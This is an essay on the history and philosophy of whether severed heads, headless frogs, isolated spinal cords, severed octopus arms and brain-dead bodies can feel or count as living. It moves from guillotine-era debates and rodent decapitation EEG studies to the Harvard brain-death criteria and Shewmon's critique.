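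Even if his theory is true, it implies only that the prisoner no longer exists after the cut. The head might still contain a new subject. Haller had left the same possibility open for his finger, but it is much more serious for a head, which contains a whole brain.

Cabanis had other arguments that don't depend on his theory of the self. He said that the head loses blood too fast for the brain to think. He also said that feeling takes attention and time, and cited his own elbow, which he had once broken in three places without noticing for a quarter of an hour. The second argument is a fair point about pain, but a head that felt no pain might still see.

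Cabanis's last argument was that a blow to the back of the skull or the top of the spine can knock someone out or kill them instantly, and that those who come round remember nothing. Missing memories are weak evidence that they felt nothing, since people can forget experiences. The argument is also in some tension with his defence of the guillotine. Soemmerring had complained that the blade crushed the neck, and Cabanis replied that it cut like lightning. But a cleaner cut jolts the brain less, so a blunter blade might have brought unconsciousness sooner.

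### Languille's eyes

The doctors did not reassure everyone. In November 1803, according to Turner, medical students seized the heads of seven guillotined criminals and shouted at them, but got no response. Half a century later, the Belgian painter Antoine Wiertz depicted in a triptych what a severed head might think and see (*Photographing the Guillotine*, The Appendix, 2014). A La Vie des idées review (2013) of Anne Carol's medical history of the guillotine concludes that public unease about surviving heads never fully went away.

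The most famous report dates from 28 June 1905, when a doctor named Beaurieux watched the execution of the murderer Henri Languille. Mind Hacks reproduces much of his account in English. For five or six seconds after the blade fell, the eyelids and lips twitched irregularly. Beaurieux waited several more seconds, until the spasms had stopped, then called "Languille!" The eyelids rose slowly and evenly, the eyes fixed on his, and the pupils seemed to focus. After several seconds the lids closed. He called again and the same thing happened, with an even more penetrating look. A third call had no effect.

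If Beaurieux remembered accurately, the lids lifted twice after he had shouted and the eyes pointed towards him. He interpreted them as "undeniably living eyes" looking at him. A reflex might explain some of this. The nerves for hearing and the nerves that move the eyes and lids connect in the brainstem, which stays with the head, so a loud noise could in principle move the lids after the cortex had failed. This explanation does not fit perfectly, because people usually blink at a sudden noise, and Beaurieux insisted that the lids rose smoothly. The lids may also have moved by themselves, and the calls happened to come just before. He had no comparison that would rule this out, such as a period of silence or a call using someone else's name.

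The timing also counts against his interpretation. By his own account, the first call came perhaps eight seconds or more after the cut, and the second look came several seconds later. When experimenters compressed men's neck arteries, the men slumped unconscious within about that time, even though they hadn't lost the blood already in their heads.

Beaurieux may also not have been a neutral observer. Gonzalez-Crussi's *Headlessness and sensibility* retells a short story by Villiers de l'Isle-Adam, who died in 1889, in which a surgeon arranges with a condemned colleague that, when called, the severed head will wink three times with one eye. The head gives half a wink and then stops. If Beaurieux knew the story, he may have gone to the prison half expecting a response. By contrast, two doctors who reported to the French Academy of Medicine in 1956 described the eyes of severed heads as motionless,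 with wide pupils, although they too thought death by guillotine was not immediate. A prison chaplain of about the same period, however, said he had seen a head blink when he blessed it.

The fictional surgeon's method was better because a signal arranged in advance is harder to mistake for a reflex than a look is. A head that winked three times with the correct eye would be good evidence of understanding. According to Mind Hacks, the popular story that the chemist Antoine Lavoisier planned to blink for as long as he could after his execution in 1794 is apparently a myth.

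### Recordings from decapitated rats

Later researchers recorded electrical activity from the heads of rats, because laboratories often kill rodents by decapitation and need to know whether it hurts. Mikeska and Klemm decapitated six rats in 1975 and found that the EEG stayed activated for an average of about 14 seconds (range 5.6 to 29.5) and went flat after about 27 seconds. They took the fast activity as a sign of discomfort and pain. In response, the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) advised against the method and recommended that anyone who had to use it drop the head into liquid nitrogen at once.

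Critics soon noticed that similar fast activity occurs in deeply anaesthetised animals and in dreaming sleep. They also had Derr's 1991 estimate that the oxygen in a severed rat's head falls too low for consciousness within 2.7 seconds. That figure is a calculation about oxygen, though, and nobody had measured awareness directly.

van Rijn, Krijnen and colleagues (2011), in *Decapitation in Rats*, designed an experiment to find out which parts of the signal matter. They used 22 rats that already had electrodes on the cortex from an earlier study, and lost five when the electrodes came off. Of the remaining 17, nine were awake and eight were under surgical anaesthesia. The researchers recorded a 30-second baseline, cut off the head with a small guillotine, and went on recording for at least five minutes.

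In the awake rats, the EEG was flat after about 17 seconds, which the researchers defined as having no more than 10% of its power left. They were more interested in fast activity between 13 and 100 cycles per second, which they associated with alertness and the capacity to feel pain. Its power halved every 3.7 seconds. They concluded that a rat is probably unconscious within three or four seconds.

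That conclusion depends on where they set the threshold. They found that sleeping rats had 78% as much power in the fast band as waking rats. Since sleep is not deep unconsciousness, they chose a lower threshold, 50%, to be safe. But the data don't support 50% over other thresholds. A threshold of 25%, for example, would give 7.4 seconds on the same curve.

A worse problem is that the EEGs of the anaesthetised and awake rats, which looked quite different before the cut, were nearly the same afterwards. Van Rijn and colleagues offer two explanations. The power of the EEG may not track consciousness well, in which case we can infer little from the 3.7 seconds about when awareness ends. Or the cut may be such a strong stimulus that it briefly woke the anaesthetised animals, in which case even an anaesthetised rat might feel its beheading. The first seems more likely, but the experiment can't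 rule out the second.

Soemmerring would have been interested to learn that the severed heads made chewing movements about once a second for some 15 seconds, and that the anaesthetised heads chewed too. Unless the cut had woken them, a head can grind its teeth without any awareness.

The researchers also recorded the "wave of death", about 50 seconds after decapitation in the awake group and about 80 seconds in the anaesthetised group. They took it to mark the border between life and death. Science News' *‘Wave of death’ may not be a last gasp* reported that another group disputed this within months. In either case, the wave comes long after the EEG has gone flat, so it has little bearing on how long a head can feel.

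In 2013 another team decapitated ten rats under minimal anaesthesia. Turner reports that activity in several frequency bands rose for nearly 10 seconds and that the signal was flat within 15 seconds. The team compared the rise to changes in calves after their throats were cut, and concluded that nociception continues in the head. This is a narrower claim than saying the rats were in pain. The anaesthesia was meant to stop them from feeling anything, so the recordings suggest that the cortex still responds to the injury in a way that might have been painful in a waking animal.

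The choice of marker makes a similar difference in larger animals. *Electrophysiologic evidence of loss of consciousness in cattle during slaughter* summarises a study of five calves in which slow waves typical of unconsciousness appeared 4.4 to 6.9 seconds after a neck cut. The EEG went flat after 18.8 to 24.9 seconds in four of the calves and after more than two minutes in the fifth, so using a flat trace as the marker would put the end of awareness several times later. The calves' heads were still attached, so these times can't be applied directly to a guillotined head.

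Clarkson, Martin and McKeegan (2022), in *A review of methods used to kill laboratory rodents*, say it is still unclear which EEG patterns indicate consciousness and which only responsiveness. The visual cortex of decapitated mice responded to flashes of light for 10 to 15 seconds, but it can also respond under a general anaesthetic, so these responses don't settle the question. Clarkson and colleagues therefore advise using the longest estimates of how long consciousness lasts until someone resolves the dispute. They also find that breaking the neck, when done properly, stops cortical activity sooner than decapitation, probably because it concusses the brain. This partly supports Cabanis's remark about blows to the neck, but not his confidence in a clean cut.

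A guillotined person is therefore most likely aware for a few seconds at most, and perhaps not at all if the blow stuns the brain. About 15 seconds is a cautious upper limit, and Soemmerring's 15 minutes is impossible. These estimates are for a warm brain that uses oxygen quickly. Turner cites a study in which the severed heads of eels showed signs of life for up to eight hours. The AVMA had dropped its objection to decapitating rodents by 2000, but it said in its 2020 guidelines that decapitation alone is not a humane way to kill fish and should be followed immediately by destroying the brain.

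## The headless frog and the spinal cord, 1853 to today

Jean-Joseph Sue thought the guillotine hurt the trunk as well as the head, but his only evidence was that headless bodies move. In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger offered much better evidence for a similar claim. He showed that a headless frog switches to a different movement when its usual one can no longer work, and he concluded that the spinal cord feels and wills without the brain.

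Pflüger was attacking a theory that the English physician Marshall Hall developed in the 1830s. Hall held that in a reflex a signal travels from the skin to the cord and back out to the muscles, and that the mind plays no part. Whytt had studied the same movements a century earlier, but kept a role in them for his sentient principle. Huxley describes the experiments that support Hall's theory. The nerve of a frog's leg joins the cord by two roots. If an experimenter cuts the rear root and then injures the foot, the frog does not respond. If he cuts only the front root, the frog shows signs of great pain but can't move the leg. So signals enter by the rear root and leave by the front one. If he leaves both roots intact and cuts across the cord higher up, the injured leg pulls away at once, while the front half of the frog shows no distress.

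Physiologists call an animal in this last condition, with a working cord and no connection to a brain, a spinal animal.

### Pflüger's experiment

Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, reconstructs the experiment from the instructions in nineteenth-century textbooks.

1. The experimenter removes the frog's head or destroys its brain, hangs the body from a hook and touches one thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid.
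2. The frog wipes the acid away with one of its feet.
3. The experimenter rinses the frog in water and waits five minutes.
4. He amputates the foot that did the wiping and puts acid on the same thigh again.
5. The frog typically wipes with a different foot, or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface if there is one.

Hall could treat the first wipe as a reflex. The second was harder for him to explain, because a fixed connection between skin and muscle should only have made the frog wave its stump. Pflüger thought that the frog had chosen a new means to the same end, and that choosing is a sign of consciousness. He defined consciousness vaguely, equating it with life, and life with motion. But he clearly meant that the spinal cord produces it independently of the brain.

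Pflüger drew a bolder conclusion, quoted by Huxley, about a kitten whose spinal cord had been cut in two. The front half of the kitten cries, runs, bites and scratches. Pflüger held that the back half feels, wills and moves just as voluntarily, and that the kitten therefore has two souls. By a soul he meant a function of grey matter, the tissue of the brain and spinal cord that contains the nerve cell bodies. Each half of the kitten has grey matter that keeps working after the cut.

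When Trembley cut a polyp in two, each half grew what it lacked and became a whole animal. Pflüger's kitten regrew nothing after its spinal cord was cut and remained one organism with one heart, yet on his view it contained two subjects. As with Aristotle's insects, it is unclear how many subjects there were before the cut. The lower cord's feelings may once have been part of the same experience as the brain's, or they may always have been separate from it. Pflüger tested the cord only after cutting it, so his results fit both possibilities.

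### Lotze's reply

The philosopher Rudolph Lotze soon objected that the cord might be producing movements that the nervous system had acquired while the frog still had its brain. After a lifetime of wiping its skin, a frog may have a cord that can produce the movement without the brain. Lotze could therefore say that the movement shows that a mind once guided the frog, not that one is guiding it now.

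Klein thinks the main difficulty for Lotze is that spinal frogs solve problems they can't have met before. Huxley describes one that few frogs can have practised. An experimenter holds one of the frog's legs at a right angle to its body and touches that leg with acid. The other leg slowly rises to a matching position, until its foot can rub the acid off.

Lotze could answer that the cord stores a general routine for bringing a foot to any point on the skin, wherever the leg is. People who learn to scratch an itch don't have to relearn how in every posture. This answer is reasonable, but it makes his theory hard to test, because a routine that copes with every new posture would produce the same behavior as the ability that Pflüger described.

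Later experiments have confirmed part of Lotze's idea. *Metaplasticity and behavior*, a review of learning in the cord, describes animals that received food whenever a certain reflex, an electrically triggered relative of the knee jerk, was stronger than usual. The reflex gradually grew stronger, and after long training it stayed strong even when the experimenters cut the cord. The brain had detected the connection with food, so a cord can store what an animal learned with its brain. However, a stronger reflex is much simpler to store than a way of wiping acid off a raised leg.

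### How much brain the frog had lost

Some of the most impressive behaviour came from frogs that still had part of the brain as well as the spinal cord. Friedrich Goltz reported in 1869 that a frog that met an inverted jar while swimming to the surface would go back down, swim out from under the jar and come up again. He also found that a frog without its cerebral hemispheres would hop towards a window when he irritated its hind legs, and would hop around a barrier in the way. Klein describes the jar frog as having no brain, which is probably too strong, since Huxley lists swimming among the abilities of a frog that has lost only its hemispheres.

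Early reports often called an animal "decapitated" without saying where the cut was. ("Miracle" Mike, a chicken that toured American sideshows for 18 months after a botched beheading, had probably kept much of his brainstem.) Later experimenters were more careful, and Huxley and Klein together show fairly clearly what a frog loses as the damage extends further down the brain.

| What the experimenter has removed | What the frog can still do | What it has lost |
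|---|---|---|
| Cerebral hemispheres | See, swallow, jump, swim, keep its balance | Acting without a prompt, feeding itself |
| Also the optic lobes | Jump | Sight, balance in difficult positions |
| Also the cerebellum | Breathe, turn over when placed on its back, push away irritants | Jumping |
| Also the medulla, leaving only the cord | Wipe off acid, even from a leg in an odd position | Breathing, turning over |

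In 1871 William Rutherford reported that a frog with its whole brain removed still switches to its other foot after one is amputated. Pflüger's result therefore doesn't depend on brain tissue he had failed to remove. Klein points out that physiologists agreed on these facts quite easily once they specified where they had cut, but continued to disagree about what the facts meant.

### Lewes's defence of choice as a mark of feeling

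Pflüger's ablest ally was George Henry Lewes, an English critic and philosopher who repeated the experiments and added his own. In the late 1850s he proposed two signs that an animal feels and wills, which were choice and spontaneity, or acting from an inner impulse without an outside stimulus. He later dropped spontaneity, partly because frogs without cerebral hemispheres lack it. He also came to think the word only named actions whose stimulus we can't see. On this view, a dog that wags its tail at its master is responding to a stimulus just as much as a dog with a divided spinal cord that wags when someone tickles its belly.

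Choice was then the sign that mattered, and Lewes found it in Pflüger's frog. He also had a more general argument.

1. We attribute feeling and will to other animals because of some observable feature of their behaviour.
2. Whichever feature we pick, an experimenter can find it in a headless animal.
3. So either headless animals feel and will, or we have no reason to think that intact ones do.

Lewes experimented on a frog whose spinal cord he had cut about halfway down the back. When he irritated the front of the frog, it crawled away on its front legs and dragged its hind legs. When he put acid on the hind legs, they tried to crawl while the front legs lay still. Lewes argued that if failing to join the first movement shows that the hind legs have lost their will, then failing to join the second shows the same of the front legs, even though they are still connected to the brain. He concluded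 that each segment of the cord has a will of its own.

The second premise is too strong. A spinal frog doesn't look for food or flee to a safer place, so we could choose a more demanding sign of feeling, such as eating without a prompt, which a headless frog would not show. That sign might exclude some animals that do feel, but Lewes had said that no sign would separate the two groups.

The first premise is also doubtful, because behaviour isn't our only evidence. I might infer that my neighbour is in pain from his groans, his words and a nervous system like mine. The frog's trunk shares only some of these features, so we can reasonably be less confident that it feels pain without doubting that the neighbour does. Lewes would still be right that this doesn't prove that the trunk feels nothing.

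### Huxley's head and trunk

Huxley accepted that the headless frog acts with purpose, and in 1870 he used this to challenge the belief that a soul controls the body.

1. Cut a frog in two between the medulla and the rest of the brain, and send the pieces a hundred miles in opposite directions. Each will act with as much apparent purpose as before.
2. Either the soul is in both pieces, or it is in only one.
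3. If it is in only one, the other piece acts purposively without a soul. In that case Descartes was right that a mechanism can do such things.
4. If it is in both, it is either indivisible or divisible.
5. An indivisible soul would have to act at two points two hundred miles apart, or extend over the whole distance. Huxley couldn't see how such a soul would differ from matter.
6. A divisible soul would have to be extended, so it would also be a kind of matter.

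The fifth step is the weakest. Whytt had already argued that an immaterial soul could act in separated parts, and Huxley's remark that he can't see the difference hardly refutes him. If one mind can act in two pieces of a frog on the same table, moving them two hundred miles apart shouldn't matter much, though the distance makes Whytt's position look odd.

Huxley's list also omits the possibility that the pieces have two different souls, neither of which is part of the other. Aristotle said this about divided insects. A follower of Leibniz could add that the cord's soul was there before the cut. Huxley did say that Pflüger's two souls were the only logical option for anyone who grants the frog a soul. But Pflüger's souls are functions of grey matter, so accepting them means giving up an immaterial soul.

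None of this settles whether either piece feels anything. Huxley said he had deliberately avoided the question of consciousness because it was "a totally insoluble problem". People constantly do things for a purpose without being aware of it, as when a walker steps around a puddle while talking. A frog's simpler actions might all be like that. If so, the head's behaviour is no better evidence of experience than the trunk's. The argument that the head has experience would then have to rest on the frog brain's resemblance to the human brain.

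### People who feel nothing in their legs

Huxley nevertheless thought that the cases of spinal cord damage that Cabanis had cited gave some reason to deny that the cord can feel. When someone irritates such a patient's foot, his leg draws up violently, though he feels nothing and cannot raise the leg or hold it still. Huxley inferred that the lower part of the man's cord has no connection with his consciousness. Without evidence to the contrary, he said, we may assume the same about the frog.

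This is a good argument against the view that the patient himself feels pain in the leg. It is also a good reason to doubt that complicated movements always involve feeling, since we can explain why the leg draws up without supposing that anyone feels the irritation. Doctors now see similar movements in brain-dead patients.

But Huxley went further in his Belfast lecture of 1874. Klein quotes him as saying that a frog's cord is unlikely to be conscious because "a man's is not". The patient's report can't establish that about a man's cord, because the patient speaks with a brain that no longer receives signals from the lower cord. He would say he felt nothing whether the cord was insensible or in agony. Haller's argument about his severed finger had the same flaw.

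Lewes raised a similar objection in 1877. Huxley had argued that the brain is the seat of consciousness because serious damage to its front part makes people lose consciousness. Lewes replied that destroying the medulla stops breathing, yet nobody concludes that the medulla is the only organ of breathing. Besides, the loss of the brain's consciousness does not show whether the cord has a separate consciousness.

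Huxley conceded that logic could not refute the belief that the injured man's spinal cord was conscious. He relied instead on a legal maxim that treats what does not appear as if it did not exist. The maxim is sensible when we would expect to find evidence of a thing if it existed. Here the injury has cut the only route by which experience in the cord could be reported, so both sides would expect no report. Huxley's anatomical argument was better. The cord lacks the forebrain structures whose damage makes people unconscious, and he thought evolution made it likely that other vertebrates resemble us in this respect. This makes experience in the cord improbable, but how improbable depends on whether those structures are necessary for any experience or only for the kind that people report.

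### Why the experiments did not settle the dispute

Klein argues that no further experiment on frogs could have settled the dispute. If purposive behaviour is a reliable sign of consciousness, the results show that spinal frogs are conscious. If no behaviour is a reliable sign, the results leave the question open and give no reason to think that consciousness controls what an intact frog does. Huxley accepted this consequence in 1874. He didn't deny that animals are conscious, but compared their consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without affecting it. Philosophers now call this view epiphenomenalism.

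William James saw that either side could extend its argument indefinitely. One side could argue from the cord, which acts intelligently and is supposedly unconscious, that the brain's intelligence is just as mechanical, while the other could argue from the conscious brain that the cord must be conscious too. Klein connects this with the contemporary philosopher of mind David Chalmers's point that nobody can measure consciousness directly, so researchers have to start with principles about which signs reveal it, and these don't come from their experiments.

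In Klein's account, the dispute ended around 1900 because the reflex theory was more useful. Physiologists who explained movements by chains of stimulus and response kept making discoveries, and psychologists from Pavlov to B. F. Skinner extended the approach to behaviour in general. In 1911 the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon gave students directions for Pflüger's experiment and added only that purposive movements need not be intended. He suggested that the frog was probably repeating movements it had developed earlier, the same reply Lotze had given. Klein says Cannon offered no real argument for this and was reporting a convention.

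Clinicians still follow this convention. *Neurological examination of Pacific harbor seal (Phoca vitulina richardii) pups* notes that a land mammal with a completely severed spinal cord still pulls back a pinched foot but has no conscious response, because the signal can't reach the brain. The examiners therefore looked for more than withdrawal, such as a pup turning towards the place they had squeezed. This is a sensible test of whether signals reach the brain, but it would not detect feeling in the cord, because the examiners assume there is none.

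Klein goes further and suggests that the rival positions on whether consciousness affects behaviour are conventions, which are neither true nor false. It doesn't follow that whether the cord feels is also a matter of convention. Physiologists may choose how to investigate the question, but a spinal frog either has an experience when the acid touches it or doesn't. Pflüger concluded that the cord feels because he thought nothing else could explain what it does, so each successful mechanical explanation from the reflex theory weakens his argument.

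### Spinal cords that learn

Later work suggests that the cord is more capable than either Hall or Lotze thought. Researchers have trained rats after cutting the cord in the upper back. *Learning about time within the spinal cord* describes the procedure, in which a rat receives a shock to a muscle of one hind leg whenever the leg is extended. The rats gradually keep the leg bent for longer, which reduces the number of shocks. Because training begins after the cut, the cord can't have acquired this response from the brain.

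*Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* reports how researchers located the learning by putting a local anaesthetic into different parts of the isolated cord. The anaesthetic disrupted performance when applied around the third and fourth lumbar segments, in the lower back, but not higher up near the tenth thoracic segment or at the tail end. Cuts between the first and fourth lumbar segments made little difference. A short stretch of cord therefore seems to be enough for the learning.

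A study in mice, published in *Science* in 2024, identified some of the nerve cells involved. RIKEN's *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought* describes the work, which Aya Takeoka and her colleagues did on spinal cords without input from the brain. They tested the mice in pairs, with their hind legs hanging freely. When the first mouse's leg drooped too far, both mice received a shock, regardless of the position of the second mouse's leg. After ten minutes, the first mouse was holding its leg up and the second was not. The shocks alone couldn't explain the change, because both mice had received them.

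The next day the researchers swapped the roles. The mice that had learned on the first day still held their legs up, although this no longer controlled the shocks. The team also used six strains of mice, each with a different group of spinal nerve cells disabled. Learning required cells near the top of the cord that express the gene *Ptf1a*, and remembering required cells near the bottom that express the gene *En1*. When the researchers silenced the *En1* cells on the second day, the cords behaved as if they had never been trained. Stimulating these cells made the mice regain the safe position 80% faster.

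These experiments show that the spinal cord can associate harmful stimuli with the position of a leg and retain the association for at least a day. Injury signals can also make the cord more excitable for a long time, so that later stimuli produce stronger responses. This sensitisation is a feature of nociception, and in an intact animal it can make pain worse.

RIKEN says that the mouse cord associates "an unpleasant feeling" with the position of the leg. This wording is loose, because the researchers measured shocks and leg positions, not feelings. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, propose a useful test for such claims. They don't count a function as sufficient evidence of feeling in an animal if an artificial system could perform it with no independent evidence that the system feels. A very simple program could learn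 to keep a motor raised to avoid a signal, so what the mouse cords did fails this test, though that doesn't show that a cord feels nothing.

Lewes would still have welcomed the rat findings. If learning from harm were enough to show experience, a few segments of spinal cord would contain a subject, and an intact rat might contain several. Anyone who finds that absurd can deny that learning is enough, but should then be equally cautious about treating similar learning as evidence of pain in a whole animal with a very simple nervous system.

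### Severed octopus arms

An octopus's arm is a better candidate than a frog's leg for a body part that can feel. Huxley noted that a frog's severed leg doesn't react to a pinch or a hot wire, because the grey matter stays behind in the spinal cord. An octopus's arms, by contrast, contain about 350 million of its roughly 500 million nerve cells, while its central brain has only 45 to 50 million (Carls-Diamante, 2022, *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*). Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the optic lobes and the arms.

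*Preliminary in vitro functional evidence for reflex responses to noxious stimuli* (Hague, Florini and Andrews, 2013) reports tests on the severed arms of common octopuses. Scientific American's *Even Severed Octopus Arms Have Smart Moves* describes the experiment. The team killed ten octopuses that other researchers had used, removed the arms and kept them in chilled seawater for up to an hour. When they pinched a hanging arm, it shortened and curled into a corkscrew within a second, then slowly relaxed. Acid and tap water had a similar effect. Arms lying flat also moved away from the stimulus, and many bent at a point that worked like a temporary joint.

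Earlier experiments found that the suckers of a severed octopus arm kept grasping things for up to three hours, and more strongly than those of an intact octopus. When the arm was pricked with a needle, the skin around the prick flinched and the arm pulled away, but it also bent so that its suckers were likely to touch the needle. *Designing Brains for Pain* (Key and Brown, 2018) cites another experiment in which isolated arms accepted a sardine but rejected one soaked in quinine, a bitter chemical.

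The arm can therefore detect harmful stimuli and respond differently to food and poison without a brain. *Arm injury produces long-term behavioral and neural hypersensitivity in octopus* (2014) reports that in a related species, which can shed an injured arm, nerves in both injured and uninjured arms stay unusually excitable for at least 24 hours afterward. But nociception alone could explain all of this. *Identification of molecular nociceptors in Octopus vulgaris* reports that a severed arm retreats from acetic acid, whereas a living octopus also grooms and hides the affected arm, apparently under central brain control. Even so, grooming would be a poor general test of pain, since Pflüger's frog tended its own thigh without a brain.

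Key and Brown conclude that the arm's choices between foods are local reflexes and don't depend on the animal's feeling pain. They are right about the second point, because the arm is no longer attached to the animal. They also claim that octopuses can't feel pain at all, based on a theory that awareness requires one network of nerve cells to monitor and predict what another is doing. They find no suitable network in the octopus brain. If the theory is right, a severed arm presumably can't feel pain either, but the theory is much more controversial than the observation that the arm has reflexes.

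An argument that octopuses feel pain may offer little support for the idea that their severed arms do. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* holds that detecting damage becomes an experience through central monitoring and evaluation, and a severed arm has lost its connection to the centre. The arm would need the relevant kind of monitoring within itself. Carls-Diamante offers evidence that might help show this. The nerve cord running along each arm combines information from its suckers, may form a map of the arm and may store recent activity for minutes or even an hour. The brain, by contrast, doesn't seem to contain a map of the body.

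For these reasons Carls-Diamante suggests that each arm might have its own field of consciousness. If so, this is true in living octopuses too, and cutting off an arm would isolate a subject that already existed. The severed arm would keep its skin and muscles, so it could still respond to touch, unlike a disconnected human hemisphere. But Key and Brown explain these same reactions as reflexes. Deciding between the two accounts would require knowing whether the arm's nervous system, attached or severed, can produce experience.

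## Brain death and the end of the organism as a whole, 1968 to today

A headless frog can live for a while without breathing because it takes in oxygen through its skin. Humans can't get enough oxygen this way and depend on the medulla to keep them breathing. Sensors there detect carbon dioxide building up in the blood and trigger signals to the chest muscles. If the medulla fails, breathing stops, and the heart stops within minutes for lack of oxygen. But the heart generates its own rhythm and can beat even outside the body, so once hospitals had mechanical ventilators, they could keep it beating in a body whose brain had permanently stopped working.

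Such a brain has usually died because it swelled. *Controversies in the Determination of Death* (2008), a white paper by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president, describes how this happens. A head injury, a stroke or a period without oxygen damages brain tissue, which then swells. The skull can't expand, so the pressure rises and keeps blood out, which damages more tissue and causes more swelling. Eventually no blood enters the skull, and the pressure may push the brain downwards and crush the brainstem.

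In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors declare these patients dead while their hearts were still beating. The patient had to be completely unresponsive, make no effort to breathe without the ventilator, show no reflexes and have a flat EEG. Doctors had to find the same signs a day later, and rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, which can mimic them. Later codes allowed for spinal cord reflexes, which often return. There was good evidence that nobody recovered from this condition. De Georgia, in a history of brain death, mentions a report from the same year on 90 patients who met similar criteria. None survived, and all had extensive dead brain tissue at autopsy.

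The committee was less clear about why someone who will never wake up is dead. It called its report *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, but only a living person can be in a coma. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *The Metaphysics of Brain Death* (1995), points out that the committee openly gave practical reasons for the change. Unconscious patients were using scarce resources without any apparent benefit to themselves, and other patients were dying for lack of organs. These were good reasons to want a new rule, but they don't show that the unconscious patients were dead.

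### The brain as the body's integrator

American law accepted brain death as death before anyone had fully worked out the argument for it. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model statute of 1980, a person is dead if circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" have. In 1981 James Bernat, Charles Culver and Bernard Gert published the best-known defence of the second rule. They distinguished the definition of death, the criterion that shows when the definition is met, and the bedside tests that show when a patient meets the criterion.

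1. An organism dies when it permanently stops functioning as a whole. Some of its parts may go on working after that.
2. The brain is necessary for the organism to function as a whole, because it generates, connects and controls the body's complex activities.
3. So when the whole brain has permanently stopped working, the organism is dead.
4. A ventilated body with a destroyed brain is therefore "merely a group of artificially maintained subsystems".

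This argument doesn't depend on experience. A dog dies in the same sense as its owner, and the brain matters only because of what it does for the rest of the body. The first step is hard to dispute, since stem cells that survive for two weeks in a dead mouse don't make the mouse alive. The second is a claim about physiology that can be tested on a ventilated body. If the brain keeps the body working as a whole, a body without a working brain should soon fail, even on a ventilator. A presidential commission reported in 1981 that this happened, and that in adults the heart usually stopped within two to ten days.

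### Shewmon's survivors

In 1992 a nursing home in California consulted the neurologist Alan Shewmon about a 14-year-old boy who was legally dead. The boy had jumped onto the bonnet of a slow-moving car, fallen off and hit his head, and within four days doctors had declared him brain-dead. His parents refused to accept it. The doctors, who expected his heart to stop anyway, agreed with the parents to withdraw everything except the ventilator and basic fluids for 48 hours. He survived. Shewmon, who had defended brain death in one form or another since 1981, examined him and confirmed the diagnosis. The boy began puberty in this condition and died of untreated pneumonia on day 63. Shewmon told the President's Council in *Response to the Council's White Paper* (2007) that this case made him rethink the whole subject.

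In 1998 Shewmon published a collection of more than a hundred documented cases in which the heart kept beating for over a week after brain death. How long a body lasted depended partly on age, on what had destroyed the brain and on the state of the other organs. In the longest case, the body had already lasted more than 14 years.

This patient, whom Shewmon calls T.K., caught meningitis at four and a half and had lost all brain function by his second day in hospital. The pressure in his head was so high that the joints of his skull split apart. He had four flat EEGs, the last more than eleven years after the first. He spent about half his remaining time at home, where his carers gave him food and fluid through a tube without constantly adjusting the amounts. He grew in normal proportions, eventually weighed 75 kilograms, and recovered from heart failure, shock and several infections. When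 he died, after twenty and a half years in this state, the autopsy found a calcified shell in his skull with gritty material inside, and no nerve cells under the microscope.

Shewmon lists other functions, not belonging to any one organ, that at least some brain-dead bodies keep without the brain's help. These bodies balance their salts and fluids, clear wastes, heal wounds, produce a fever in response to infection and keep themselves warm, though at a lower temperature and with the help of blankets. A few have carried pregnancies. A survey published in 2003 found 11 attempts, lasting between 36 hours and 107 days, to support a brain-dead pregnant woman until her fetus could survive. McMahan finds it implausible that a fetus that matures and is born alive has been growing in a corpse.

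Critics said that some of Shewmon's patients might not have been brain-dead, and that the cases were "anecdotes yearning for a denominator". The first complaint doesn't apply to T.K., whose autopsy leaves little doubt about the diagnosis. The second is fair, because Shewmon chose patients who had survived, so his collection can't show how common survival is. He agrees that nearly all brain-dead bodies fail within days, but adds that almost nobody tries to keep them going, because doctors normally either take the organs or switch off the ventilator once they make the diagnosis. Even if survival is rare, one good counterexample is enough to refute the claim by Bernat and his colleagues that the brain is necessary for the organism to function as a whole.

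Shewmon also has an argument that doesn't depend on rare cases. An injury high in the neck can cut the spinal cord off from the brain. This affects the trunk in nearly the same way as destroying the brain, and Shewmon found that the chapters on managing the two conditions in intensive care were almost interchangeable. If a body without the brain's control is only a collection of organs, then so is the body of a paralysed patient who is awake and talking. That patient would be a conscious being without a living organism, which almost nobody believes.

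The neurosurgeon Ben Carson, a member of the Council, objected that the vagus nerve still connects such a patient's brain to the gut. But surgeons used to cut branches of the vagus to treat stomach ulcers, and nobody thought those patients stopped being organisms.

### The Council's reply

The President's Council conceded in its white paper that the brain is not the body's integrator, and that integration comes from many parts working together. But most of its members still thought that brain death is death, so they looked for a different account of what makes an organism a whole.

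The Council proposed that an organism, unlike a stone, has to work to stay in existence by taking what it needs from its surroundings. To do this, it must be open to signals from the world, be able to act on the world, and have a "felt need" that drives it to act. A comatose patient who breathes without help meets all three conditions, because her body registers the lack of oxygen and pulls in air. A conscious patient whose broken neck leaves her unable to breathe alone is also alive, because consciousness is another form of openness to the world. Once a patient has permanently lost both the drive to breathe and all signs of consciousness, the Council argued, the organism has died, even if a ventilator keeps the chest moving.

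The account fits ordinary judgements well, such as people's reluctance to bury a body that is still breathing. It also explains why the source of the breathing might matter, which the integration argument did not.

The Council allows that the felt need can be unconscious, since a patient in a deep coma can still have the drive to breathe. But a need that nobody is aware of isn't felt in any ordinary sense. Without awareness, the drive is a chemical sensor connected to a muscle, much like one of Marshall Hall's reflexes. T.K.'s kidneys also responded to what his body needed, and his gut took in food from outside. The Council could say that T.K. did not get air and food for himself, because the ventilator and the tube supplied them. An early fetus doesn't get them for itself either. It has no drive to breathe and presumably no experience, yet it is plainly alive. The Council limited its account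 to higher animals, but these include human fetuses.

Shewmon asked the Council whether the drive was supposed to be physiological or conscious. Floyd Bloom, a neuroscientist on the Council, answered that it was consciousness, and said that a body without the capacity for it might be alive but was not a person. The white paper, however, rejects the idea that a person can die while the organism lives on. Shewmon also described a girl with a brain tumour who could not breathe and showed almost no brain function, but had a weak cough and blinked when someone touched her right eye. She was alive by the legal tests, but on the Council's account she was probably already dead, because neither reflex amounts to breathing or consciousness.

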